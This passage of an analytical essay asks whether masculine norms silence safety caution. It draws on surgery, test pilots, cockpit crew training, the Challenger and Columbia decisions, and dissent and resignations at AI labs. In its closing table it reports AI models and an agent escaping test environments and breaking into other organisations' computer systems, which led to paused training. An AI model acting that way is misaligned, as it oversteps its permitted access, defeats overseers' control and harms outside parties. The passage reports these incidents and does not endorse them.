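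This rivalry resembles a masculinity contest, but Mawuena and Wilkinson did not study masculinity, and experts of either sex may resent advice from outsiders. Outsiders may also keep quiet because they don't know enough. The study relies on what doctors remembered and chose to tell an interviewer. Their hospitals often lacked blood and intensive care beds, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

The surgeons ridiculed caution. They called anaesthetists "petty", and one anaesthetist had heard them say that his specialty pampered patients. The anaesthetists kept objecting anyway because, like the Gulf oil workers who could shut down a platform, they had the power to stop work. An operation cannot start until they put the patient to sleep. An X-ray technician who sees a misplaced wire has no such power, so the same ridicule could easily silence him.

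In interviews and observations, Mui, Martimianakis and colleagues found that surgeons were expected to look confident and bold in front of other surgeons, while nurses and anaesthetists cared more that they were cordial and professional. Everyone wanted a surgeon who was in control in an emergency. Given these different expectations, a surgeon might find it easier to admit doubt to a nurse than to a fellow surgeon, whereas fear of superiors alone would predict the opposite.

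Hierarchy is probably the main reason why trainees and nurses keep quiet in front of senior surgeons, and it can explain the silence in Bosk's case without reference to masculinity. It cannot by itself explain why consultants hold back from warning their equals, or why some of Edmondson's heart teams spoke up when others with the same chain of command did not. Professional territory and the surgeon's own behaviour explain much of what hierarchy does not. The clearest evidence of a masculine norm in surgery is still Kellogg's, but it concerns trainees who stayed late to look tough rather than colleagues who saw a danger and said nothing.

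## Test flying, cockpit training and the Challenger launch

Pilots usually share the danger they create, so they have a stronger reason than surgeons to be careful, yet they have a reputation for bravado. Since the late 1970s airlines have trained junior crew to contradict captains, and at least one air force has made admitting mistakes part of being an elite pilot. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is harder to explain by masculine norms, because engineers openly objected to the launch.

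### Test pilots in legend and in the record

In *The Right Stuff* (1979), a book about American test pilots and the first astronauts, the journalist Tom Wolfe describes men who believed a pilot either had a certain unnamed quality or did not. When a colleague died, they tended to conclude that he had lacked it. This belief protects the survivors' confidence but discourages them from asking what was wrong with the aircraft.

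Wolfe puts a career Navy pilot's chance of dying in an accident over 20 years at 23 per cent (about 1.3 per cent a year), not counting combat. That figure covers Navy pilots in general, not test pilots. Writers often repeat that about one test pilot a week died in the 1950s, but this can't be converted into a death rate without knowing how many test pilots there were. Even an accurate rate would not show that bravado caused the deaths, because test pilots' job was to fly aircraft with unknown faults.

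Much of the test-pilot legend comes from Chuck Yeager, who broke the sound barrier in the Bell X-1 on 14 October 1947. Two nights earlier he had fallen from a horse and broken two ribs. He saw a doctor off the base so the Air Force would not ground him, but he told his friend Jack Ridley, the project's engineer, who cut him a piece of broom handle so he could lock the aircraft's door despite the pain. Fear of losing the flight explains his secrecy better than fear of looking weak, which would probably have led him to hide the injury from Ridley too.

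The flight depended on careful preparation. Yeager generally flew a little faster each time, and engineers studied the results before he went up again. At about 94 per cent of the speed of sound, he pulled back on the controls and the nose did not respond. He reported this, and Ridley worked out that Yeager could control the aircraft by tilting the whole horizontal tail. If Yeager had kept quiet to look capable, he would have gone supersonic without a reliable way to raise or lower the nose.

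Other pilots had less preparation. On 27 September 1956, Captain Milburn Apt became the first person to fly at more than three times the speed of sound, on his first flight in the rocket-powered X-2. He turned for home while he was still going too fast, lost control and died. The Air Force was running out of time to reach this speed before it handed the aircraft to NACA, the civilian agency that preceded NASA. That deadline explains why Apt flew so fast on his first X-2 flight at least as well as his temperament does.

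The next rocket plane, the X-15, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and killed one pilot. Its pilots rehearsed each flight in a simulator. In *Digital Apollo* (2008), a history of how people and computers shared control of spacecraft, David Mindell describes test pilots who wanted recognition as engineers and professionals. They had founded a professional society in 1955. Despite their methods, the work was still dangerous. At one death per 199 flights, a pilot who flew 20 times would have had about a 10 per cent chance of dying.

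In modern test programmes, people outside the cockpit make many of the decisions. Engineers and pilots write a plan that lists each manoeuvre and its limits, starting with the easiest manoeuvre. Technical and safety boards review the plan before anyone flies. During an American military test, crew members and engineers can call "knock it off" to stop a manoeuvre, much as workers on the Gulf platforms could stop production.

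Test pilots, despite their macho image, also have to report difficulty as part of the job. They use the Cooper–Harper scale, which NASA published in 1969, to rate an aircraft's handling from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 means excellent handling, and 10 means that the pilot will lose control during part of the task. A pilot who hides his struggle to keep the aircraft level gives the engineers a false rating and may endanger the next pilot.

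Organisational researchers have rarely studied test pilots. Most evidence about them comes from histories and memoirs, which over-represent famous men and dramatic flights. Research on pilots' attitudes and on speaking up in the cockpit mainly covers private, airline and military pilots.

### Does a "macho" attitude predict accidents?

American flight students learn that being macho is dangerous. *Flight Experience, Risk Taking, and Hazardous Attitudes in Glider Instructors* (Blais, 2010) describes a programme that Berlin and colleagues developed in the early 1980s to improve pilots' decisions by changing their attitudes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then published training documents on five hazardous attitudes, with a questionnaire for pilots to score themselves. The Mobility Forum's *QUICKSTOPPERS* (2020) gives a typical thought for each attitude,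 and the FAA teaches pilots a reply to each thought.

| Attitude | Typical thought | Reply that students learn |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-authority | "Do not tell me" | The rules are usually right |
| Impulsivity | "Just do it now" | Think first |
| Invulnerability | "It will not happen to me" | It could |
| Macho | "I can do it, no problem for me" | Taking chances is foolish |
| Resignation | "What is the use?" | I can make a difference |

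The FAA describes the macho attitude as a trait of individual pilots rather than a group norm, and its teaching materials warn that women can have it too. The thought typical of the attitude, "I can do it," is also ambiguous, because a pilot with 10,000 hours who says it about a crosswind landing may be right.

The questionnaire was meant mainly for teaching, and some of the first researchers to study it doubted the whole concept. Lester and Bombaci (1984) asked pilots why they might take a risk and gave them five explanations to choose from, one for each attitude. Forty-three per cent of the pilots' choices reflected invulnerability, about twice what random answers would produce. But a pilot who feels both macho and invulnerable can pick only one answer, so the macho attitude may look rarer than it is.

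Blais also cites an investigation of 50 fatal accidents in private and other non-airline flying, in which invulnerability was again the most common hazardous attitude. Readers of an accident report know that the pilot crashed, so they may see a sense of invulnerability in a decision that looked ordinary at the time.

To predict accidents, researchers need to measure attitudes separately from the accidents themselves. Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, recruited visitors to an FAA website, of whom just over 400 completed every exercise. He distinguished risk perception (recognising how dangerous a situation is) from risk tolerance (how much danger a person will accept to reach a goal). For example, one pilot may fly into a storm because he doesn't realise how bad it is, while another may recognise the danger and accept it.

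Pilots who perceived less risk had been in a slightly larger number of hazardous events, such as running low on fuel. Risk tolerance had no significant relationship with these events, though Hunter had expected one. This counts against the macho explanation, in which a pilot sees the danger and accepts it to prove himself. Poor risk perception is not obviously macho either, since Bauerle's survey of men in physical jobs found no link between masculinity and how much danger the men saw.

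*A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking in Helicopter and Small Airplane* reports a similar result from a study of 23 pilots. In a sorting task that measured automatic associations, pilots who associated bad weather less strongly with risk had been in hazardous events more often. With so few pilots, one or two people could have changed the result.

Self-confidence is a slightly better predictor. *Predicting Pilots Risk Taking Behaviour* (Molesworth and Chang, 2021) cites a 2005 study by Hunter in which self-confidence correlated with incidents at 0.208, which means it accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in incidents between pilots. The results were mixed in a survey of 205 Indian Army aviators. Those with less self-confidence had been in more hazardous events, but those who had been in accidents were more self-confident than those who had not. Confidence could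 be a result of these events, since a narrow escape may shake it and surviving an accident may restore it.

Another Indian study, *Risk Perception and Safety Attitudes in IAF Rotary and Fixed Wing Aviators*, did link hazardous events to a tendency to take risks among Air Force helicopter pilots. Military helicopter crews may have to choose between the mission and their safety more often than private pilots do, which might explain why Hunter's result was different.

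Unreliable questionnaires weaken any correlation between pilots' attitudes and accidents, so the true effects could be larger than the published ones. Hunter's Aviation Safety Attitude Scale has 27 statements, which researchers group into self-confidence, risk orientation and safety orientation. *Safety at high altitude*, a study of Italian pilots, tested whether the statements in each group measured the same thing, using Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when they do. Alpha was 0.7 for self-confidence, 0.5 for risk orientation and only 0.2 for safety orientation, which the researchers dropped.

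Surveys can only include living pilots, so they will understate the effect of recklessness if the most reckless pilots are the most likely to die. Hunter's volunteers were also visitors to a government safety site, which reckless pilots may rarely visit.

Air forces might select for boldness. Hunter describes research on 322 student Navy aviators in which those who took more risks on a computer test were slightly more likely to pass flight training, with correlations below 0.2. A study of 883 Air Force trainees found no such link. Quick gambles on a computer test may also depend more on reaction speed than on courage.

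In one survey, pilots said they would take more risks to get home for Thanksgiving or Christmas than to deliver medicine to a remote village. If a norm of heroism drove their risk-taking, we would expect the reverse. Wanting to be home for dinner is a common reason to fly into bad weather. In *Plan Continuation Error and the Five Hazardous Attitudes*, Rosser (2025) considers how attitudes might combine with the tendency to continue a failing plan.

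Training on these attitudes may still help. Furedy (2019), in *Gender Differences and their Relation to Hazardous Attitudes in Pilot Training*, repeats the FAA's statement that training in decision-making has reduced in-flight errors by up to 50 per cent, though this is the best result rather than a typical one. The courses also teach pilots to recognise hazards and weigh options, so a fall in errors would not show that making pilots less macho had caused it.

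### Training crews to challenge the captain

On 27 March 1977 a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still on the foggy runway. The collision killed 583 people. In *What aviation safety can teach surgery about culture*, Knight (2026), a surgeon who served as an Air Force flight surgeon, blames a steep "authority gradient", the difference in power between the captain and the rest of the crew. The first officer believed they did not have clearance, but said so too softly and did not insist. This is Knight's opinion, and the flight engineer did speak up. He asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway, and the captain said it was. The crew were also close to their legal limit on working hours, which gave the captain a reason to hurry.

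In 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, killing ten people. The captain had been working on a landing gear problem, and his crew had mentioned the fuel without making him understand how urgent it was. Investigators recommended teaching captains to involve their crews and junior crew members to be assertive.

This became *crew resource management*. Captains learn to explain their plan and invite objections, and junior crew members learn to become more direct if nobody responds. A first officer might begin with "We have 15 minutes of fuel", then say "We need to land now", and finally take control. Crews practise emergencies together in a simulator and afterwards discuss who noticed what and whether they said so.

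The training addresses hierarchy directly, and there is good reason to think hierarchy matters. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1994) reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of them, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. A captain can simply correct a first officer's mistake, whereas a first officer who notices the captain's mistake has to challenge his boss. But captains may also take the controls in bad weather, which would raise the figure even if first officers spoke freely.

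*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations of the training and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. There was too little evidence to say how much the training reduced accidents.

Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to test whether cockpit training prevents them. If one flight in a million ended in a serious accident and the training halved that rate, researchers would need about 46 million flights with untrained crews and as many with trained crews to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An airline with 1,000 flights a day would take about 125 years to make 46 million. Airlines also introduced better warning systems, engines and simulators over the same decades, so researchers cannot tell from the long fall in accidents how much the training contributed.

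In July 1989 an engine on United Flight 232 broke apart and disabled the DC-10's flight controls. The captain, Al Haynes, asked his crew for ideas and accepted help from an off-duty instructor travelling as a passenger. They steered with the throttles and crash-landed at the airport in Sioux City, Iowa, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Haynes credited the crew's cockpit training. One case can't show how often such training works, but it does show a captain gaining respect by asking for help.

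Some pilots' objections to the training support the masculinity explanation. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999) recall in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* that sceptics called the early courses "charm school". Charm schools taught young women manners, so the name implied that listening to colleagues was feminine. Later courses dealt more with concrete tasks, and most pilots accepted them, but a small minority kept rejecting the ideas.

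Pilots can also accept shared authority without giving up the old ideal. For *Resistance Through Consent?*, Ashcraft (2005) interviewed commercial airline pilots about sharing authority with the crew, and she argues that they went along with the change while protecting their professional identity and control. For instance, a captain might describe listening as something a strong leader chooses to grant. The first officer may then speak more freely, which is the purpose of the training, but his freedom depends on the captain's goodwill. Researchers could look for this in simulators by comparing how often first officers object when the captain has invited objections and when he has forgotten to.

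### Admitting error in the Israeli Air Force

Israeli Air Force pilots are expected to expose their own mistakes to colleagues in a debriefing after each flight. *Upgraded Masculinity* (Wasserman, Dayan and Ben-Ari, 2018) examines how this practice changed what it meant to be a pilot. The air force pushed pilots towards openness by recording flights, emphasising safety and requiring them to criticise themselves and one another. The pilots then made openness a new way to excel, competing over how professionally they could analyse an error. A man who did this well showed that he belonged to the elite.

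Wasserman and colleagues call the result an "upgraded" masculinity, because the men adopted practices people often consider soft without losing their dominant position. The pilots still had to prove themselves, but by a different standard, much as supervisors on Point Delta proved themselves by getting their team home unhurt. Adams objects that both the Wasserman study and Ashcraft's end by describing one dominant masculinity in aviation, when a workplace may have several.

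The recordings could be a simpler explanation for the pilots' honesty. If everyone is about to watch a video of a bad turn, denying it will only make the pilot look dishonest. To see whether the norm has changed, researchers could compare how readily pilots admit mistakes that the recording shows and mistakes that only the pilot knows about, such as a moment of panic or a warning light he noticed late. If pilots admit both equally readily, the cameras cannot be the only reason.

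Pilots who compete to be self-critical may admit technical errors that show how high their standards are, but not that they were frightened. They may also accept criticism from other pilots but resent it from mechanics. Wasserman and colleagues found that pilots could be patronising, which suggests that the new openness did not extend equally to everyone. Because they studied masculinity rather than crashes, their research does not show whether the debriefings prevented accidents.

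### The engineers who objected to Challenger

On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall below freezing. Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments to keep hot gas from escaping.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, was worried about timing. When a booster ignites, the joint opens slightly and the O-ring has a fraction of a second to fill the gap. Boisjoly was fairly confident that the seal would work in the first 170 milliseconds, but much less confident about the period from 170 to 330 milliseconds. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill the gap. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), he had seen grease between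 the O-rings that was "black just like coal", a sign that hot gas had passed the first seal. The forecast for the Challenger launch was about 26°F (−3°C).

That evening Thiokol's engineers presented their case by telephone to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the disaster, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by this but would not launch against the contractor's advice. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* (2000) recounts that Larry Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

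Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat" and put on his management hat. The four managers present decided to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

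The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, and another manager, Joseph Kilminster, signed it in Utah. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Fear of looking timid did not keep Boisjoly, Thompson or McDonald quiet, but it might have affected others. About ten engineers attended the private discussion. As Boisjoly remembered it, none spoke in favour of launching, but only he and Thompson argued hard against it. In terms of Granovetter's threshold model, the others may have needed to see more than two people object before objecting themselves. They may also have thought that the two best-informed people had already made the argument.

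Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, then decided not to pass Thiokol's concerns up to the next level, as he confirmed to the Commission. The officials who gave final approval did not know that the engineers had objected and still disagreed after their managers changed sides. Training only junior staff to speak up would not have fixed this problem.

Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Normally Thiokol had to convince Marshall that it was safe to fly. That evening, he said, his team tried to prove that the booster would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Boisjoly had the same impression. When the managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also passed a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to show that temperature did not matter.

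The engineers could have made a stronger case with data that Thiokol and NASA already had. The discussion that evening focused on flights with damaged seals, and damage had occurred at both low and high temperatures. Including the undamaged flights makes the link between cold and seal damage much clearer.

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with heat damage to O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
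| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random selection from the 24. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest flights is C(20,3) / C(24,7), where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flights from *n*. That is 1,140 / 346,104, or about 1 in 300. The dividing line between warm and cold is somewhat arbitrary, since someone chose it after seeing the data, but the result is still striking. This calculation might not have persuaded Marshall, but it shows that part of the failure was an incomplete analysis, which courage would not have corrected.

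### Masculinity or the normalization of deviance?

Maier (1997), in *Gender Equity, Organizational Transformation and Challenger*, uses the disaster to show what is wrong with "masculine management". Messerschmidt, in the chapter *Managing to Kill*, notes that everyone involved in the launch decision was a man, which earlier investigations had ignored, and asks how ideas about masculinity shaped what they did.

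The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains the decision to launch Challenger by the *normalization of deviance*, in which people repeatedly see something that violates their expectations, find a reason to accept it, and come to treat it as normal. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When the first ones did and the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers judged the erosion to be within a safety margin. Each new case then looked less alarming because it resembled the last.

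The Presidential Commission reported that NASA placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, after damage to a backup seal. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The officials in charge of the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, and several inches of paperwork certifying Challenger as ready did not mention the O-rings.

Like seven years without a blowout on an oil rig, 24 safe shuttle flights proved little about safety. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the shuttle would have a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 flights safely. Managers who took those flights as proof of a safety margin could therefore have been honest but badly wrong.

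Vaughan's theory differs from the more familiar account, in which managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) calls that account the "amoral calculator" model. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan spent years reading flight readiness documents and engineering drawings for her research, and learned about the joints from Boisjoly and from Leon Ray of NASA. Documents from before the disaster are valuable because their writers did not know it would happen.

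The masculinity and normalization accounts can be compared on particular facts.

| Fact | Masculinity | Normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|
| NASA kept flying with eroded seals | Possible, if managers saw caution as weakness | Explains it well: each safe return made erosion seem more acceptable |
| Managers postponed the launch on 27 January because of crosswinds | Hard to explain if caution cost them status | Explains it well: they had not come to treat the crosswinds as acceptable |
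| Engineers, who were also men, objected | Requires a different masculine norm among engineers | Explains it partly: they had accepted erosion, but only in familiar temperatures |
| Lund changed his mind when told to think as a manager | Possible, if managers prized boldness more than engineers did | Explains it only partly: a demanding customer and a senior boss explain more |
| Reinartz did not pass on the objection | No specific prediction | Explains it partly: he may have seen a familiar problem that his own level could settle |

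The sex of the decision-makers explains little by itself, because men postponed the launch for crosswinds one day and approved it the next. The postponement also weakens the claim that managers could not bear to look cautious. The important difference may be that nobody had to prove crosswinds were dangerous.

The masculinity account could still hold if managers and engineers proved their manhood in different ways, a manager by making a hard decision with incomplete information and an engineer by standing behind his calculations. That would fit the several masculinities Adams found on the platform, and it would explain why Mason's remark about hats had such force. But the explanation needs separate evidence that Thiokol's managers thought of boldness as manly, and none of the best-known remarks from that evening mentions manhood. By contrast, the welder who asked George whether he was gay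 for using protective cream was clearly questioning his manhood.

Vaughan's account has gaps too. It explains years of growing tolerance for damaged seals better than it explains the last half hour, when Thiokol's engineers refused to treat the cold as normal and their managers excluded them from the decision. Vaughan also had better access to NASA's side than to Thiokol's. Pressure from NASA, Thiokol's customer, and authority within the company best explain that half hour. McDonald testified that Thiokol had to reassess its data because NASA did not find the recommendation acceptable.

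The loss of a second shuttle provides another test of the two accounts. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth 16 days later. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan describes how investigators again traced the technical failure to an organisational one. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

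A woman, Linda Ham, chaired the team managing Columbia's final mission. This undermines any explanation that relies on the decision-makers all being men, though a masculine norm may still have influenced them, since women can enforce one. Before both the Challenger and Columbia disasters, shuttles had repeatedly returned safely despite a known fault, and engineers had to show that something was wrong before managers would act.

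## What is known about caution and dissent inside AI labs

There is no good evidence yet that AI labs, the companies that build the most powerful AI models, treat caution as unmanly. Some of their staff have publicly accused them of recklessness, and others say they keep quiet at work. They mostly cite competition, money and a feeling that one person's objection will change nothing.

There is no well-known study of masculine norms, psychological safety or safety climate inside a leading AI lab. The companies may survey their own staff, but outsiders would rarely see the results.

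AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover which concerns employees might raise, what stops them, how their employers assess concerns and what channels exist for reporting them. Respondents could report ridicule as a barrier, but masculinity is not a listed topic. AIWI lets people leave out their employer's name and says it will not compare companies. This protects respondents but prevents the results from showing whether one lab punishes caution more than another.

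### Public rhetoric

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the most explicit praise of masculinity by the head of an AI company in January 2025, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that corporate culture needed more "masculine energy". He was talking about companies in general, and did not say that engineers should worry less about danger. A month later the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Vance, who does not work in an AI lab, made worry sound feeble but did not mention manhood.

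People who want faster progress also have names for those who don't. "Doomer" mocks the pessimism of people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. "Decel", short for "decelerationist", refers to people who want to slow AI down. It may also mock a man's masculinity, because it sounds like "incel", a word for men who cannot find a sexual partner. Journalists use similar labels. Gizmodo used "AI doomlord" for a researcher who had resigned, and Platformer used "doomer CEOs" when imagining how Zuckerberg might defend Meta's campaign against state AI laws.

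None of this shows how a team behaves. Engineers may use "decel" only as a joke, and a team that never uses the word may still keep its most cautious member off the best projects. Kellogg's evidence from surgery was much stronger because she watched how senior trainees treated interns who tried to go home on time. Comparable evidence from an AI lab would be a documented case of an engineer losing standing for requesting a delay.

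In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. In a 2025 post, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company described this approach as treating current systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". Zvi warns against concluding that OpenAI merely "looked silly" over GPT-2 without working out why the decision was a mistake. Being laughed at for caution may well make a company less cautious next time, though that embarrassment need not involve masculinity.

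According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, also objected that the post biased the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Thiokol's engineers faced the same burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch. Under such a rule, a company can reject a warning even if everyone there respects the person who gives it.

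### What departing staff say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his social media post: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff understood the risks, he said, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible.

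This resembles Hunter's distinction between pilots who don't recognise a danger and pilots who accept it. In Coxon's account, OpenAI doesn't recognise the danger, while Anthropic accepts it. Anthropic's staff accept it because of an argument about competitors, which could convince them even if they had no wish to look brave.

Coxon's post also doesn't describe managers suppressing a warning. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. This rivalry resembles the "dog eat dog" norm of a masculinity contest culture, but that norm concerns rivalry among colleagues,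 and people who are desperate to beat another lab may still be candid with one another.

Coxon asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'". Fortune (2026) notes that this was his main call to action. The question suggests he thought some of them kept quiet out of fatalism, like the B-52 pilot at Fairchild who saw no point in saying anything.

Neither company immediately answered a request for comment, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *'Gambling with our lives'*). An Anthropic spokesperson later replied that the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards (ContentGrip, *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*).

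David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He wrote in an Atlantic essay on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

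Robinson's main argument is that OpenAI learns by releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this method "guarantees periodic failures". The failures also grow as the systems become more capable. In industrial safety terms, this is a complaint about process safety. Trial and error can work well when failures are small and repairable, but it is a bad way to discover a failure that nobody can undo. Robinson wanted standards like those of aviation and nuclear power.

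OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. KLVI AM 560's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) adds that OpenAI had paused training on its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. This does not contradict Robinson, because a company may stop promptly after each failure and still rely too much on failures to discover what is dangerous.

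Earlier complaints were similar. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a US government-commissioned report on lab employees' safety worries. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned. According to Lawfare, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team received only about 1 to 2 per cent. In February 2026, according to HeraldNet, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because she had lost faith that the company still wanted to support her work.

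In the widely quoted parts of these statements, people describe commercial pressure and a shortage of resources, which fit the rival explanations better. Nobody describes a colleague calling them weak or unmanly. But people who resign and then write to the press have shown that they will speak up, so they may be poor witnesses to what keeps others quiet.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that ordinary researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how fast to develop the models and whether people could keep control of them. Some staff wanted to pause training and accused managers of putting the AI race first. The report was based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside the two companies. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises it.

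That split suggests hierarchy matters, but it is hard to reconcile with a statement by Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, he had written in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He may have meant senior researchers rather than executives. Executives might also be just as worried and still think their company should keep going. The Axios interviews were not a random sample, so they cannot show how many employees hold each view.

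### The Movchan survey

In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, according to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). More than half (54 per cent) had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing their shares in the company.

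The 82 per cent figure is weak evidence about the leading labs. "AI workers" could include someone adding a chatbot to a shopping website. The concerns could also be about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who thought a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's accuracy counts the same as someone who feared a disaster.

How the agency found its respondents matters even more than how many there were. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 AI workers have ever kept quiet, and that 20 per cent of them answer a survey about silence because the subject appeals to them, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The respondents would then be 60 people who had kept quiet and 14 who had not, which would put the share who had kept quiet at 81 per cent instead of the true 30 per cent.

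Even a perfect sample would not show how often people hold back. Someone with a 2 per cent chance of holding back in any given week has an 82 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 85 weeks, and a 51 per cent chance of doing so more than once. Both are close to the survey's figures. If this person had one concern a month, they would have voiced about nine in ten of them.

Movchan Agency published the survey on its own blog, and a striking number brings a firm publicity. That is a reason to check the full questionnaire before relying on the result.

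The survey is particularly unhelpful for studying masculinity because its question is about silence that felt professionally risky, which points people towards their careers. An engineer who kept quiet because his teammates would have laughed might answer no. Respondents can give fear of ridicule as a reason for their silence only if it is on the list of options. Moore's survey of pipe-trade workers did include it, though few men ticked it.

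Taken at face value, the reasons suggest fear of losing pay or a job. That fear is plausible because the sums are large. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, an employee who owned one millionth of the company would have shares worth $2 million. Fear of blacklisting is more ambiguous. If employers avoid people who complain because they see them as timid, a norm against caution may be part of why complaining hurts a career.

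In the same survey, 72 per cent of respondents said they would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Perhaps most AI workers favour a pause but assume their colleagues would despise them for saying so. But the same doubts about the sample apply to the 72 per cent figure.

### Open worry and delayed releases

Some people say alarming things about AI and keep their jobs. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. More than two months later, The New Voice of Ukraine still described him as Anthropic's head of alignment science.

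Senior people have expressed doubts too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow down. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading labs had signed a letter asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. In Granovetter's model, a letter like this can draw in people with high thresholds because they can see how many others have already acted.

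All this is evidence against a general rule that people in AI labs must hide their fears. But saying that AI might kill everyone is different from asking a team to postpone Thursday's training run, because only the request could make colleagues miss a deadline. Talk of extinction can even add to a company's prestige. Huamani notes that sceptics see it as a way to make the products seem all-powerful.

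Hubinger's job may also protect him, since worrying about AI is part of an alignment researcher's work. Mawuena and Wilkinson found that doctors spoke up most readily about dangers within their own specialty. An engineer whose job is to make models more capable might get a cooler response to the same remark.

Stopped work is better evidence than statements, because it has a cost. There were several examples in 2026.

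| When | What stopped or slipped | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests and took steps to pause training | Their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training again | Another of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment |
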